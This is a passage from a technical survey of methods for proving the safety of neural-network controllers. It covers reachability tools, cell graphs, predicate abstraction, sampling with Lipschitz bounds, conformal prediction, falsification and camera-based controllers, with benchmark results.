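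| Cart balances a pole | 4 | – | 500 | 10 s | proved for a smaller starting set | 227 s |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 | 40 s | unknown | 95 s |

CORA proved 14 of the 23 benchmark variants and found violations in seven. One of the proofs, for the cart and pole, covers only a starting set 40 percent as long as the original in each of four dimensions, or 2.6 percent of its volume.

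The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a system is to verify. CORA handled the quadrotor's 12 variables in half a minute but failed on the spacecraft's four, although the spacecraft's equations of motion are linear and the quadrotor's are not. The spacecraft appeared stable in simulation, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the computed set "explodes over time". The spacecraft's starting positions span 36 units in each direction, compared with only 0.05 for the car, so the network has to be bounded over a much wider region.

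The two robot controllers are the same size and perform the same task. CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly for the standard controller, which made the proof about 180 times slower.

Results from different tools are not always comparable. The benchmarks hold each action constant until the next decision, but immrax, another of the four tools, supports only controllers that update the action continuously, so it analyses a slightly different system.

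### Cells as a graph

A simpler method can follow a policy over time when the policy chooses from a list of actions. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) divides the state space into cells. A network verifier lists the actions the policy can take in each cell, and the plant model bounds where each action can lead. The method then links each cell to every other cell that overlaps the regions these actions can lead to. The system is safe if no path in the resulting graph leads from a starting cell to an unsafe one.

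Each cell needs to be analyzed only once, however many paths pass through it. Because there are finitely many cells, a search of the graph eventually stops finding new ones. The cells it has found then form an inductive invariant, and if none is unsafe, the proof holds for any number of steps.

The method still loses precision at every step, because it rounds each region up to whole cells. In the two-neuron loop, states in the cell [0.5, 1] with actions in [−1, −0.5] lead to [0, 0.75]. This region overlaps the original cell, so the cart can stay there forever in the graph, although the real cart leaves at once. If the cell is halved, [0.75, 1] leads to [0.25, 0.625] and [0.5, 0.75] leads to [0.125, 0.5], so neither half leads back to itself except at the boundary point 0.5.

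Julian and Kochenderfer split cells that linked to themselves in this way when they verified a policy for the mountain car, a standard test problem. The car's engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. With 341,523 cells, they proved that the car reaches the top from every starting state. The tool ReluVal computed all the action sets in 73 seconds and found 344,127 possible cell-action pairs. More than 99 percent of the cells therefore had only one possible action, and treating the network separately lost very little precision. Testing 100 random states per cell instead missed one of the pairs.

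The proof succeeded for disturbances to the car's acceleration of up to 0.25. In simulations, the car still reached the goal with disturbances of up to 0.5, even when the worst disturbance was applied at every step. Smaller cells might narrow this gap.

They also applied the method to VerticalCAS (VCAS), which advises pilots to climb or descend and is loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. VCAS uses nine small networks, one for each previous advisory. The graph had 3.65 million cells, and computing the action sets took 175 processor-hours. The analysis showed that no encounter starting 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, with no advisory active, ends in a near mid-air collision.

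This guarantee assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot responds immediately, with an acceleration within set limits. For most advisories the limit is a third of gravity, and the proof fails if it is raised to half. The proof also fails if the pilot may take up to three seconds to respond. A late response can carry the aircraft past the intruder's altitude, which makes the system reverse its advice, and the pilot may then follow the old advice again. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by preventing the system from reversing more than once. To check this, they added the recent advisories and the number of reversals to each state in the graph.

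In the 2026 comparison, CORA found violations in five of eight VerticalCAS cases. The task differs from the one in the earlier proof, so the violations do not contradict it. The intruder starts about 130 feet below an aircraft already descending, and the two must stay at least 100 feet apart vertically from the first second, even while they are far apart horizontally. At the fastest starting descent, 28.5 feet per second, they are less than 100 feet apart vertically within two seconds even if the aircraft immediately pulls up at a third of gravity, so no advisory could have prevented that violation.

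The number of cells limits this method to a few state variables. Dividing each of a quadrotor's 12 variables into just ten ranges would produce a trillion cells.

### Policy predicate abstraction

A regular grid uses extra cells to separate states whose differences do not affect safety. Predicate abstraction instead groups states that satisfy the same conditions from a list, such as "x is at least 3" or "x is at most y". Each group is a node in the graph.

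In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann extend predicate abstraction, an older method from program verification, to neural policies. They link one group of states, A, to another, B, only if A contains a state where the policy chooses an action that can lead from that state to B. This avoids the spurious links that a cell graph can contain, but each test must include both the network and the action's effect.

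An exact solver is slow at such tests, especially because the state variables are whole numbers. Vinzent and colleagues first let the variables take any real value so they can use Marabou, a solver designed for networks. If Marabou finds no solution, there is no link. If it finds a solution with, say, x = 2.4, they search again with x ≤ 2 and with x ≥ 3, and repeat such splits until they find a whole-number solution or rule one out.

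The tests used policies with two layers of 16 to 64 neurons on planning problems where some actions can fail. In one problem, the policy stacks blocks and must not put too many on the table. The method proved the policy safe from every starting state for six and for eight blocks. On a sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states safe. On Racetrack, it proved nothing until the conditions distinguished every state, and by then grouping states no longer saved any work.

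The main alternative unrolled the problem into an exact formula with one copy of the network per step. Within 12 hours, this reached at most 12 steps on Racetrack and seven on the other problems, and it did not complete a single step for the largest networks on the tile puzzle. It still found short paths to unsafe states in some cases, so it is useful for finding errors quickly. Running the policy from every starting state took less than a second on Racetrack but ran out of memory on all other problems.

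With enough conditions, policy predicate abstraction was sometimes faster than the same method without a policy, where any action is allowed. The network makes each test harder, but a fixed policy visits far fewer states. The user still has to supply the conditions, and Vinzent and colleagues leave automating this step to future work.

### One proof per track segment

For a long task, another option is to divide the task itself. Ivanov and colleagues consider a small racing car on a track with walls. They build tracks from five kinds of segment: a straight, left and right turns of 90 degrees, and left and right turns of 120 degrees. Each segment has an entry region and an exit region, which limit the car's position, heading and speed. The proof has three parts:

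- the car starts in the entry region of some segment;
- from every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall;
- every state in an exit region lies in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

Together these conditions prove that the car safely completes any sequence of segments, including tracks that nobody has simulated. Each segment needs only a short proof, and errors do not carry over from one segment to the next because each proof starts from a fixed entry region. The entry regions act as an inductive invariant, although the car may leave them mid-segment as long as it returns to one by the end.

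The car measures its distance from the walls with 21 laser beams and makes ten steering decisions per second. Ivanov and colleagues trained one network for 90-degree turns and one for 120-degree turns, each with two layers of 64 neurons. For left turns they mirrored the inputs and outputs, and on straights they used the 90-degree network. Other small networks select the steering network from the laser readings. They can select the wrong one, for example when a corner is still out of range, so the proof of each segment has to cover the full set of networks. Adding a new kind of segment could therefore require new proofs for the old ones.

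To find the entry and exit regions, they simulated the car and computed the smallest boxes consistent with the runs. The resulting entry region is narrow. It allows 8 centimetres of variation across the track, 24 centimetres along it, and less than half a degree in heading. The speed must be exactly 2.4 metres per second.

Even so, the proofs were slow. Ivanov and colleagues divided a slightly larger entry region into 1,000 pieces for each turn, and each piece took between 6 and 12 hours on average. The four turns took about 36,500 hours of computing in total, on a machine with 80 cores. Only about 5 percent of this time went into analyzing the networks. The laser beams were a larger problem, because a beam may hit one of several walls depending on the car's exact position, and the tool has to follow each case separately. Some pieces split into more than 70 cases and took over 60 hours.

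Straights can have any length above a minimum, so they needed a different argument. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the car reaches a certain set of lateral positions, headings and speeds, and that it returns to this set after a fixed number of steps while moving forward. The car may leave the set between returns, which made such a set easier to find than one the car never leaves.

The division also helped with training. Single networks with up to 256 neurons per layer never learned to complete a lap of the test track. All these results are for a simulated car with simplified steering equations.

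### A small verified controller under a large planner

Some robots plan their routes with generative models, which have learned from examples to produce whole trajectories. These models can have millions of parameters, far too many for the methods above to verify. Nath and colleagues leave the planner out of the proof. The planner produces a path, and a network with at most 100 neurons then steers the robot along it. This network receives the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points on the path.

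Once the path is fixed, it is just a list of numbers in the computation graph. Nath and colleagues unroll all 100 steps of the small network and the plant, and use auto_LiRPA to bound every state the robot can reach from a box of starting states under any disturbance up to a given size. They add the path to a library if the bounds avoid all obstacles and end inside the goal region. Otherwise they discard it and ask the planner for another. The robot need not be able to follow the path exactly, because the bounds apply to its actual motion.

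When the robot runs, the planner proposes a new path, and the robot follows the most similar path in the library. The planner therefore influences the robot's route but cannot make it follow an unverified path. A larger library brings the robot's behaviour closer to the planner's proposal. If a verifiable path close enough to the proposal comes up in 5 percent of the planner's samples, a bound by Nath and colleagues implies that 60 samples are enough to include one with 95 percent probability. The safety guarantee does not depend on this probability, which concerns only the similarity to the planner's proposal.

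Computing the bounds took 101 seconds for a wheeled robot and 2,153 seconds for a quadcopter with 12 state variables. The quadcopter's starting set was split into four pieces, and its tracking network had two layers of eight neurons. Computing the bounds is too slow to do for a new path during flight, but comparing stored bounds with a new set of obstacles took about 0.12 seconds.

In a two-dimensional quadcopter task, 78.5 percent of the paths from one planner were safe when executed directly, and 94.4 percent were safe when the small network tracked them. Verified paths were safe from every state in the starting set. Verification improved safety much more for a wheeled robot whose paths came from a model that takes images and text as input. Without verification, only 16 percent of 50 trials were safe when the small network tracked those paths.

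The size of the tracking network affects the width of the computed sets more than its accuracy does. In tests, the robot followed its path more closely with larger networks, but the computed sets became wider because the bounds were looser. For a planner with three layers of 256 neurons, the bounds grew without limit even though the actual trajectories stayed close together.

The guarantee holds only if the plant model is correct, the obstacles are known and disturbances stay within the assumed limit. It also covers only the model's discrete time steps, which are 0.05 seconds apart for the quadcopter. A complete proof would therefore need an extra margin around each obstacle to account for motion between steps.

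## Checking the rest of the system by simulation and sampling

Many plants have no equations that a solver can use. An engineer may have only a simulator with thousands of lines of code, or a pass/fail test for each run. The first step of the split proof uses only the network, so it stays the same. In the second step, we choose a state and an action, run the simulator for one step and look at the result.

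For each cell, the check covers the pairs (x, u) where x is in the cell and u is in the cell's action set. Without the action set, the check would have to cover every action the plant accepts.

We could also simulate the closed loop directly and vary only the state, which leaves fewer dimensions to cover. If we check state-action pairs instead, a worst-case argument depends on the plant's sensitivity but not the network's, and the results remain valid after retraining if the new actions still fall inside the sets. However, many of these pairs never occur in the closed loop.

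### Sampling with a known sensitivity

Safe samples prove something about the points between them only if we know how fast the plant's response can change. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple, the Lipschitz constant, of the change in its input. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) uses separate constants for the state and the action. If F(x, u) is the next state, then

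|F(x, u) − F(xᵢ, uᵢ)| ≤ Lₓ|x − xᵢ| + Lᵤ|u − uᵢ|

for any sample (xᵢ, uᵢ).

Suppose the plant in the two-neuron loop is hidden, but we know that its sensitivities are at most Lₓ = 1 and Lᵤ = 0.5. We split [−1, 1] into four cells of width 0.5 and compute each cell's action interval from the network's weights. For example, the cell [0.5, 1] has the action interval [−1, −0.5]. In each cell, we simulate every pairing of three states and three actions, both spaced 0.25 apart, which takes 36 simulator calls in total.

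Every pair in a cell is within 0.125 of a sample in both x and u, so its next state differs from a sampled one by at most 1 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.1875. The largest |x′| in the samples is 0.75, at x = 1 and u = −0.5. For every pair, |x′| is therefore at most 0.9375, so the cart never leaves [−1, 1]. The guarantee is deterministic and has no time limit, but it depends on the two constants and on the simulator matching the real plant.

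Placing the samples better reduces the number of calls. *ReachNN* (2019) uses the same argument to bound the error of a polynomial that approximates a network, and it samples each box at its centre. Here, one sample at the centre of each cell is enough. At x = 0.75 and u = −0.75 the next state is 0.375. No pair in the cell differs from this one by more than 0.25 in x or in u, so the next state changes by at most 0.375. This gives |x′| ≤ 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75, so four calls give a tighter bound than the grid's 36. The grid is less efficient because part of the area around each edge sample lies outside the cell.

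If a test returns only pass or fail, there is no number to add the error to, but we can still use the method if we can tighten the test by the error. If all 36 grid samples stay within 0.8125, then every pair stays within 0.8125 + 0.1875 = 1. For a plant with wind, the grid must also cover the wind as a third input, which raises the number of calls from 36 to 108.

The number of inputs is the main limit. With 12 state variables and four actions, testing every combination of three values for each takes 43 million calls per cell. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) explains that some smoothness assumption is necessary because, without one, it is possible to construct systems that need arbitrarily many samples to reach a given accuracy.

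### Replaying a counterexample

If we treat the whole interval [−1, 1] as one cell, the samples again include the spurious pair x = 1 and u = 1, for which the simulator returns 1.5. We can detect that the pair is spurious by running the real policy at x = 1. It outputs −1, and with that action the simulator returns 0.5, which is safe.

A replay that stays within the invariant clears only one state. Nearby states may have the same problem, so we still split the cell and repeat the check. If the replay leaves the invariant, the violation is real for that state, although the closed loop may never reach that state.

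A check can also fail when every sample is safe but the added error crosses the limit. This happens if we sample only the corners of the four cells. The largest sample is still 0.75, but adding the error of 0.375 gives 1.125, which is over the limit of 1. A finer grid solves this with four cells but not with two, because the pair x = 1 and u = 0 leads to exactly 1 and leaves no room for any error. In that case, we have to split the cells.

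The choice of split matters in larger problems. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses the policy's actions to choose the split. On a cart-and-pole task, this left 8 percent of the starting set undecided, while halving every dimension left 22 percent.

### Sensitivities estimated from samples

A black-box simulator does not come with a Lipschitz constant, but you can sometimes derive one from physics. For example, an acceleration held for 0.1 seconds changes the speed by 0.1 times that acceleration, so the Lipschitz constant of speed with respect to acceleration is 0.1. Otherwise, people often estimate the constant from the steepest slope between samples. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) notes that such estimates aren't guaranteed to be upper bounds.

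Suppose the track has a bump between x = 0.8 and x = 0.95 that throws the cart forward by up to 1. The 36 samples include x = 0.75 and x = 1 but nothing in between. The slopes between samples are exactly 1 and 0.5, as if there were no bump. Even if we increase both slopes by 20 percent for safety, we get |x′| ≤ 0.75 + 0.225 = 0.975 and wrongly conclude that the cart stays in [−1, 1].

Methods that learn about the plant from recorded data have the same weakness. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) needs a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the gaps between data points that both hold over the whole region the system can enter. In practice, nobody knows this region in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) gets smaller sets by estimating a separate constant for each dimension, but it assumes there is enough data for the estimates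 to be valid.

DeepNNC, a tool by Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, treats the whole closed loop as a black box. It views the state at a chosen time as a function φ of the starting state, and bounds the function's minimum and maximum. If φ has Lipschitz constant l and the tool has sampled it at a and b, then between those points φ is at least

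(φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − l(b − a)/2.

For one step of the two-neuron loop without the bump, φ(−1) = −0.5 and φ(1) = 0.5. With l = 1, these samples give a lower bound of −1. The tool next samples x = −0.5, where φ would reach that bound in the worst case. The value there is −0.25, which raises the lower bound to −0.625. The true minimum is −0.5, so the bound is fairly close after three simulator calls. The tool stops when the bound is close enough to the lowest sampled value.

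DeepNNC estimates l as the steepest slope between neighbouring samples, multiplied by a factor greater than 1. Zhang and colleagues show that this estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many samples, but the tool stops after finitely many. Its proof of soundness therefore assumes that the estimate is already large enough.

They also derive a guaranteed constant, but it grows quickly with time. For each control interval of length δ, it is multiplied by

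(1 + LᵤLₙδ)e^(Lₓδ),

where Lₓ and Lᵤ are the sensitivities in the plant's differential equation and Lₙ is the network's sensitivity. If all three are 1 and δ is 0.1, the factor is 1.22 per decision and about 17,000 after 50 decisions. Even with starting states only 0.001 apart, the resulting bound on the error would be about 9.

On six benchmarks, DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds per controller. On average, it was 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 768 times faster than a parallel version of ReachNN. The table compares the areas of the computed sets for controllers with sigmoid activations. The grid search simulated 1,000 starting points and took the smallest convex shape around the results.

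| Benchmark | Grid search | DeepNNC | Verisig 2.0 | ReachNN, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 7.8 | 21 | 145 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 12 | 52 | 114 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 98 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 142 |

DeepNNC produces the smallest sets of the three tools, although on the first benchmark its set is still 26 times as large as the one from the grid search. But the comparison is uneven, because the other two tools compute bounds from the equations of the network and the plant, while DeepNNC relies on estimated slopes.

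### When the policy is the black box

BBReach, from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022), reverses the roles by treating the policy as a black box and assuming that the plant's equations are known. Treating the policy this way is normally unsound, because querying a network at some states doesn't establish what it outputs at others.

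They avoid this by adding a layer at the front of the network before training. The layer divides each state variable into equal intervals and passes on only the ends of the interval that contains the current value. All states in the same box therefore give the rest of the network the same input, so it outputs the same action. One query gives the exact action set for the whole box, whatever the network's size or activation functions. If such a policy outputs −0.75 everywhere in the box from 0.5 to 1, the cart in our example moves to a position between 0.125 and 0.625.

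BBReach moves each box through the plant's equations with its single action and merges neighbouring results to limit their number. Tian and colleagues tested it on seven tasks with two to six state variables and four networks per task. In each of these 28 cases, the system had to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. BBReach proved this for all 28, Polar for 24, and Verisig 2.0 for 11 of the 14 that it supports. Only BBReach's networks had the extra layer, so the tools did not verify the same networks.

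BBReach's running time hardly depends on the network. On an adaptive cruise control task, it took 15 seconds on one processor core with either three layers of 20 neurons or four layers of 100, while Polar's time rose from 84 to 677 seconds. Polar was faster on some small networks because those tasks required BBReach to use smaller boxes, and therefore more of them. BBReach's running time depends mainly on the number of boxes, which can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

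### Random samples and calibrated thresholds

Without equations or a Lipschitz constant, we can still sample at random. If a fraction p of all samples would violate the property, the chance that n independent samples all satisfy it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this falls below 5 percent at n = 2,995. About 3,000 samples without a violation therefore give 95 percent confidence that the violation probability is at most 0.1 percent.

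This result is weaker than the one from the 36 grid samples, but it needs no sensitivity bound, and the number of samples doesn't depend on the number of state variables. The random samples would also almost certainly find the bump in the track, which the grid missed.

The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the samples, which is a problem for the split proof. Suppose we draw pairs uniformly from the four cells and their action sets. The real policy uses only the pairs on the line u = −x, which has no area. Imagine a plant that fails whenever u is within 0.0001 of −x. It would fail at every step under the real policy, but the failing pairs make up only 0.04 percent of the total, so 3,000 random draws miss them all about 30 percent of the time.

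We therefore can't reliably infer anything about the closed loop from a probability over state-action pairs. We can instead draw only the starting state at random and let the real policy choose the actions, but this doesn't use the action set. We can also draw the state at random and use a grid and the sensitivity to u to cover all the actions in its set. This gives a probability over states that holds for every action in the set.

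A violation probability of 0.1 percent per step can add up to 5 percent over 50 steps, and this assumes that later states follow the distribution we sampled from. Counting each complete run as one sample is simpler.

We can also fit a set to the samples so that it contains most outcomes, instead of testing a fixed limit. This is the idea behind scenario optimisation. For a single number such as x′, the set is the interval from the smallest to the largest sample. We need about 4,740 samples to show, at 95 percent confidence, that at most 0.1 percent of future outcomes fall outside it. This is more than the 3,000 needed to test a fixed limit because we chose the ends of the interval after seeing the data.

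Conformal prediction sets a threshold from held-out samples. Each sample gets a score, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. To cover a new sample with probability 1 − α, we sort the n scores from smallest to largest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 scores and α = 0.1, this is the 900th smallest. This works because a new score is equally likely to take any place in the order if it comes from the same source as the others.

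With 999 scores, conformal prediction can go as low as α = 0.001 by using the largest score. It seems to need fewer samples than the direct test because its probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can have a violation rate above α. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes such probabilistic guarantees as weaker than bounds on the distance between the estimated and the true reachable set. Huang and colleagues also give a probabilistic guarantee for their camera-guided robot arm.

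### Learned plant models with calibrated errors

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to replace an unknown plant with a learned one. Its method, ReCORS, trains a second network to predict the next state from the current state and action. The real plant may be random, and its response need not be smooth.

From each starting state, ReCORS runs the policy on the learned plant for K steps. Calibration on real runs gives an error radius for each step, and ReCORS draws a region of that radius around each predicted state. A starting state passes if none of its regions contains an unsafe state. Checking simple limits on each variable only requires comparing numbers, and α,β-CROWN can check more complicated limits.

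The radii have to hold at every step of a run simultaneously. One way to ensure this is to divide the permitted failure probability α among the steps. With α = 0.1 and 50 steps, each step may fail with probability 0.002, which requires at least 499 calibration runs. The alternative is to score each run by its largest weighted error over all steps. The two methods gave almost the same result in most of the experiments.

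Ma and colleagues used 1,000 runs for calibration and 2,000 new starting states for verification. If a fraction v of these N starts passes, their lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

The square root allows for chance in the choice of starting states. With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is only 0.83 even if every starting state passes.

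Running the real system would give a stronger result than the learned model if every run were safe. A thousand safe runs, the same number used for calibration, would bound the violation probability at 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The learned model is more useful for making the policy safer through gradient-based training and for finding which starting states are risky.

The theorem also requires the 90 percent coverage to hold for every fixed starting state, but conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. The errors could therefore be concentrated in states that pass the check. We can fix this by subtracting α from the first factor instead of multiplying by 1 − α, which hardly changes the bound when nearly every starting state passes.

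ReCORS improved on five other training methods in seven settings, including a cart and pole, lane following, drones and a simulated car with 72 observed variables. On the cart and pole, ReCORS gave a high bound for at least 50 steps, while the other methods gave no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. Some of the competing drone policies also scored well on safety, but only because the drone had learned to stay in place. All the results assume that the policy observes the state perfectly.

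### Falsification

Falsification searches for a violation instead of sampling evenly or at random. A typical tool gives each run a score, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, that is positive if the run is safe and negative if it is not, then changes the inputs to lower the score. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes falsification as effective for finding errors. A violation found in the real closed loop proves that the system can fail in that simulator. A search that finds no violation does not prove the system safe, and it gives no probability of failure because it did not choose its inputs at random.

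Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, split the search in the same way as the proof. They studied an emergency braking system that uses radar up to 30 metres and a camera with an image classifier beyond that. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has far too many possible values to search, so they first left the images out:

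1. Simulate the car with a perfect classifier, and find the starting speeds and distances from which it avoids a collision.
2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starts that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. Only these can depend on the classifier.
4. Search for images in this region that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Run the complete system with those images.

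For the fourth step, they generated road images in which they could adjust the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance and the brightness. A thousand of these images showed that one classifier, AlexNet, often missed a car in the middle of the road.

The last step mattered because three of the candidates, such as 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, did not lead to a crash. The simulated car did crash with starting speeds of 25, 27 and 31 miles per hour and distances of 40, 45 and 56 metres respectively. In one of these crashes, moving the car ahead to the side of the road was enough for the system to recognise it and stop. Another classifier made an isolated error at about 5 metres, but this had no effect because the system relies on radar at that distance.

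Using the two extreme classifiers in place of an action set takes little computation, but it can miss failures. A classifier that is right in one frame and wrong in the next could cause a failure that neither extreme produces, and the third step would then wrongly discard the start. An action set that allows both answers at every step would include this case. Dreossi and colleagues say that their framework could support proofs if a verifier replaced the simulations and covered the whole uncertain region.

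*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses reachable sets to reduce the search. It analyses ordinary control code rather than a neural policy. The solver Z3 computes the range of control signals that each path through the program can produce. A program with four paths has about a million possible path sequences over ten steps. RampoNN uses a learned model to bound the plant's response to each range, and enlarges the bound at every step by an assumed limit on the model's error. It discards the sequences it can prove safe and sends the rest to a falsification tool.

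This cut the time needed to find faults by up to 98 percent. In a test on an engine controller, RampoNN found a fault in the first version after 40 seconds. A programmer's fix introduced another fault, which RampoNN found in about a minute. It found none in the third version in 17 minutes. This proves the absence of faults only for the sequences that the bounds ruled out, and only if the error limit that Tsujio and colleagues assume is correct. Conformal calibration could supply such a limit, but the guarantee would then be probabilistic.

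### Worst-case or statistical guarantees

Supporters of worst-case guarantees can point to rare failures, such as the ACAS Xu collisions that most of Bak and Tran's batches of random encounters missed. An engineer needs about 3 billion safe runs to show at 95 percent confidence that the probability of a failure is below one in a billion. A worst-case proof covers the rare states and holds even if an opponent chooses the starting state. A one-step proof over an invariant also extends to unlimited time, whereas small failure probabilities accumulate over time.

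A worst-case proof about a black box depends on a Lipschitz constant that can't be determined by running the black box. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* notes that tight Lipschitz constants are rarely available for learned control systems. When a robot touches an object or a wheel loses its grip, there may be no usable constant. A worst-case proof can also require too many samples. For the car with 72 observed variables, testing just two values of each in every combination would take about 5 × 10²¹ simulator calls, while 3,000 random runs give the same statistical bound for the car as for the cart.

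However, statistical guarantees also need an assumption that can be just as hard to check. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes simulation-based methods as more flexible and scalable, but with conclusions that depend strongly on how well the samples represent real operating conditions. For example, a bound estimated from runs on dry roads doesn't apply to icy ones. Retraining the policy also changes which states it visits, so the earlier runs no longer support the bound.

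The defence is that engineers can record real operating conditions and recalibrate when they change, whereas they can't determine the steepest slope of an unknown function from any amount of data. This argument works well for ordinary conditions, but not for conditions too rare to appear in the records.

The one-step worst-case check is the better choice for a plant with a few variables and known physical limits, because even a coarse grid can give a conclusive result. When the system is a large simulator with contacts and no known constants, a probability over complete runs is usually the strongest claim that can be justified.

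Long horizons may become less of an obstacle to worst-case bounds. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) cites an earlier result that the number of samples must grow at least like e^(nLT) in the worst case, where n is the number of state variables, L the Lipschitz constant and T the time. But L is the same whether runs move apart or come together. For a plant with ẋ = −x, L is 1, which allows the distance between runs to grow 148-fold in five seconds, although it actually shrinks 148-fold. The 2026 analysis instead uses a one-sided Lipschitz constant, which is −1 for this plant and so accounts for the shrinking. The size of a grid over the starting states still grows exponentially with n.

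## Controllers that act on camera images

Most of the proofs so far start from a region of states that the policy reads directly. A policy that reads a camera image never receives the state, so its action set over a region X also depends on the camera:

A(X) = {C(P(s)) : s in X}.

The camera P turns a state s into an image, and the controller C turns the image into an action. A network verifier can analyse C from its weights, but it has no similar description of P to analyse. No equation gives the image of a runway from the aircraft's position alone, because the image also depends on light, weather and skid marks. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) write in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that, to verify the controller, we would have to define all the images in pixel space that look like a runway.

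Much of the research on verifying image networks lets every pixel of one image vary by a small amount. This approach is poorly suited to camera motion. Estornell, Jung and Everett point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) that a slight change in camera angle can change every pixel, so the permitted variation would have to be too wide to be useful.

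A second difficulty is that a small range of states can produce a large set of images, even when there is an equation for the camera. Suppose a camera records the cart in the two-neuron loop as a row of 201 pixels, spaced 0.01 apart along the track from −1 to 1. The cart lights up the two nearest pixels, the closer one more brightly, and their brightnesses add up to 1. The controller multiplies each pixel's brightness by the pixel's position, adds the results and reverses the sign, which gives u = −x as before.

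If x lies between 0.50 and 0.51, the true action lies between −0.51 and −0.50. But each of the two pixels can have any brightness from 0 to 1, and interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so it gives u ∈ [−1.01, 0]. Over the whole track it gives [−50.5, 50.5], because it allows images in which half the track is lit. With five pixels, the range over the whole track would be [−1.5, 1.5].

Linear bounds remove the error in the small cell, where each pixel's brightness is a linear function of x. Over a wider cell, a pixel brightens and then darkens as the cart passes, so no pair of straight lines can bound its brightness tightly.

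### Geometric bounds on the image

When the scene consists of known shapes, geometry can replace the missing equation. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) does this for a robot with a laser scanner. It divides the workspace into regions, and within each region a known function maps the robot's position to its scan.

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (*Perception with Guarantees*, 2026) enclose every image that a camera could take of a known target, such as runway markings, from an uncertain position and angle. They describe the target as a set of polygons and use polynomial zonotopes to pass the uncertain corners through the pinhole camera equations. A pixel can be on only if the enclosure of some polygon covers it.

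Estornell and colleagues divide a scene into parts that can move separately, such as the cart and the pole. Each part has its own rotation or shift, which depends on the state. An existing tool, DeepG, bounds each pixel of a part by linear functions of these movements. CROWN then combines the parts into one image and carries the bounds through the controller. The resulting action bounds go into the plant's equations.

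Bounding a 100 by 100 colour image took 4 seconds per time step for a pendulum, 17 for a cart and pole, and 26 for a two-link arm. The resulting state sets were useful for several steps. They were looser for controllers trained on larger images, although those controllers may also have behaved less predictably. The bounds are sound for images that consist of such parts, as in a simple simulator, but a street scene is harder to divide this way.

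### Generative networks in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues instead learn a model of the camera from examples. They train a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns a state and a few random numbers, called latent variables, into an image, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. After training, they connect the generator to the controller. The combined network maps a state and the latent variables to an action, so the methods for state-based policies apply again.

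The method was tested on an aircraft that steers along a runway using a wing-mounted camera. The training data were 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Two latent variables represent how images vary at a fixed state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. A verifier computed the range of steering angles in each of 16,384 cells over all values of the latent variables. From any position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, the aircraft provably stays on the runway. If it starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the computed set shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

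These results cover only the images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. This reveals only missed scenes that appear in the training data, which came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway. The team also narrowed the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends. This hardly changed how close the generated images came to the training images, but the choice of range is partly a matter of judgement.

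Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, kept the generator and improved the rest of the proof. The original analysis combined every state in a cell with every action in its range, and rounded the result up to whole cells after each step. Cai and colleagues analysed the generator, controller and plant jointly, and unrolled two steps before rounding. This reduced the set in which the aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 240.

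In their second, harder task, a car must brake for a stopped vehicle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels and making 20 decisions per second. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Analysing one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even for a car 60 metres away that was barely moving. Such a car travels at most 1.5 centimetres per decision, but the analysis rounds its position to a whole cell, which brings it 60 centimetres closer each time until it appears to crash. Analysing three steps together proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found crashes in another 3,463, and 3,868 remained undecided.

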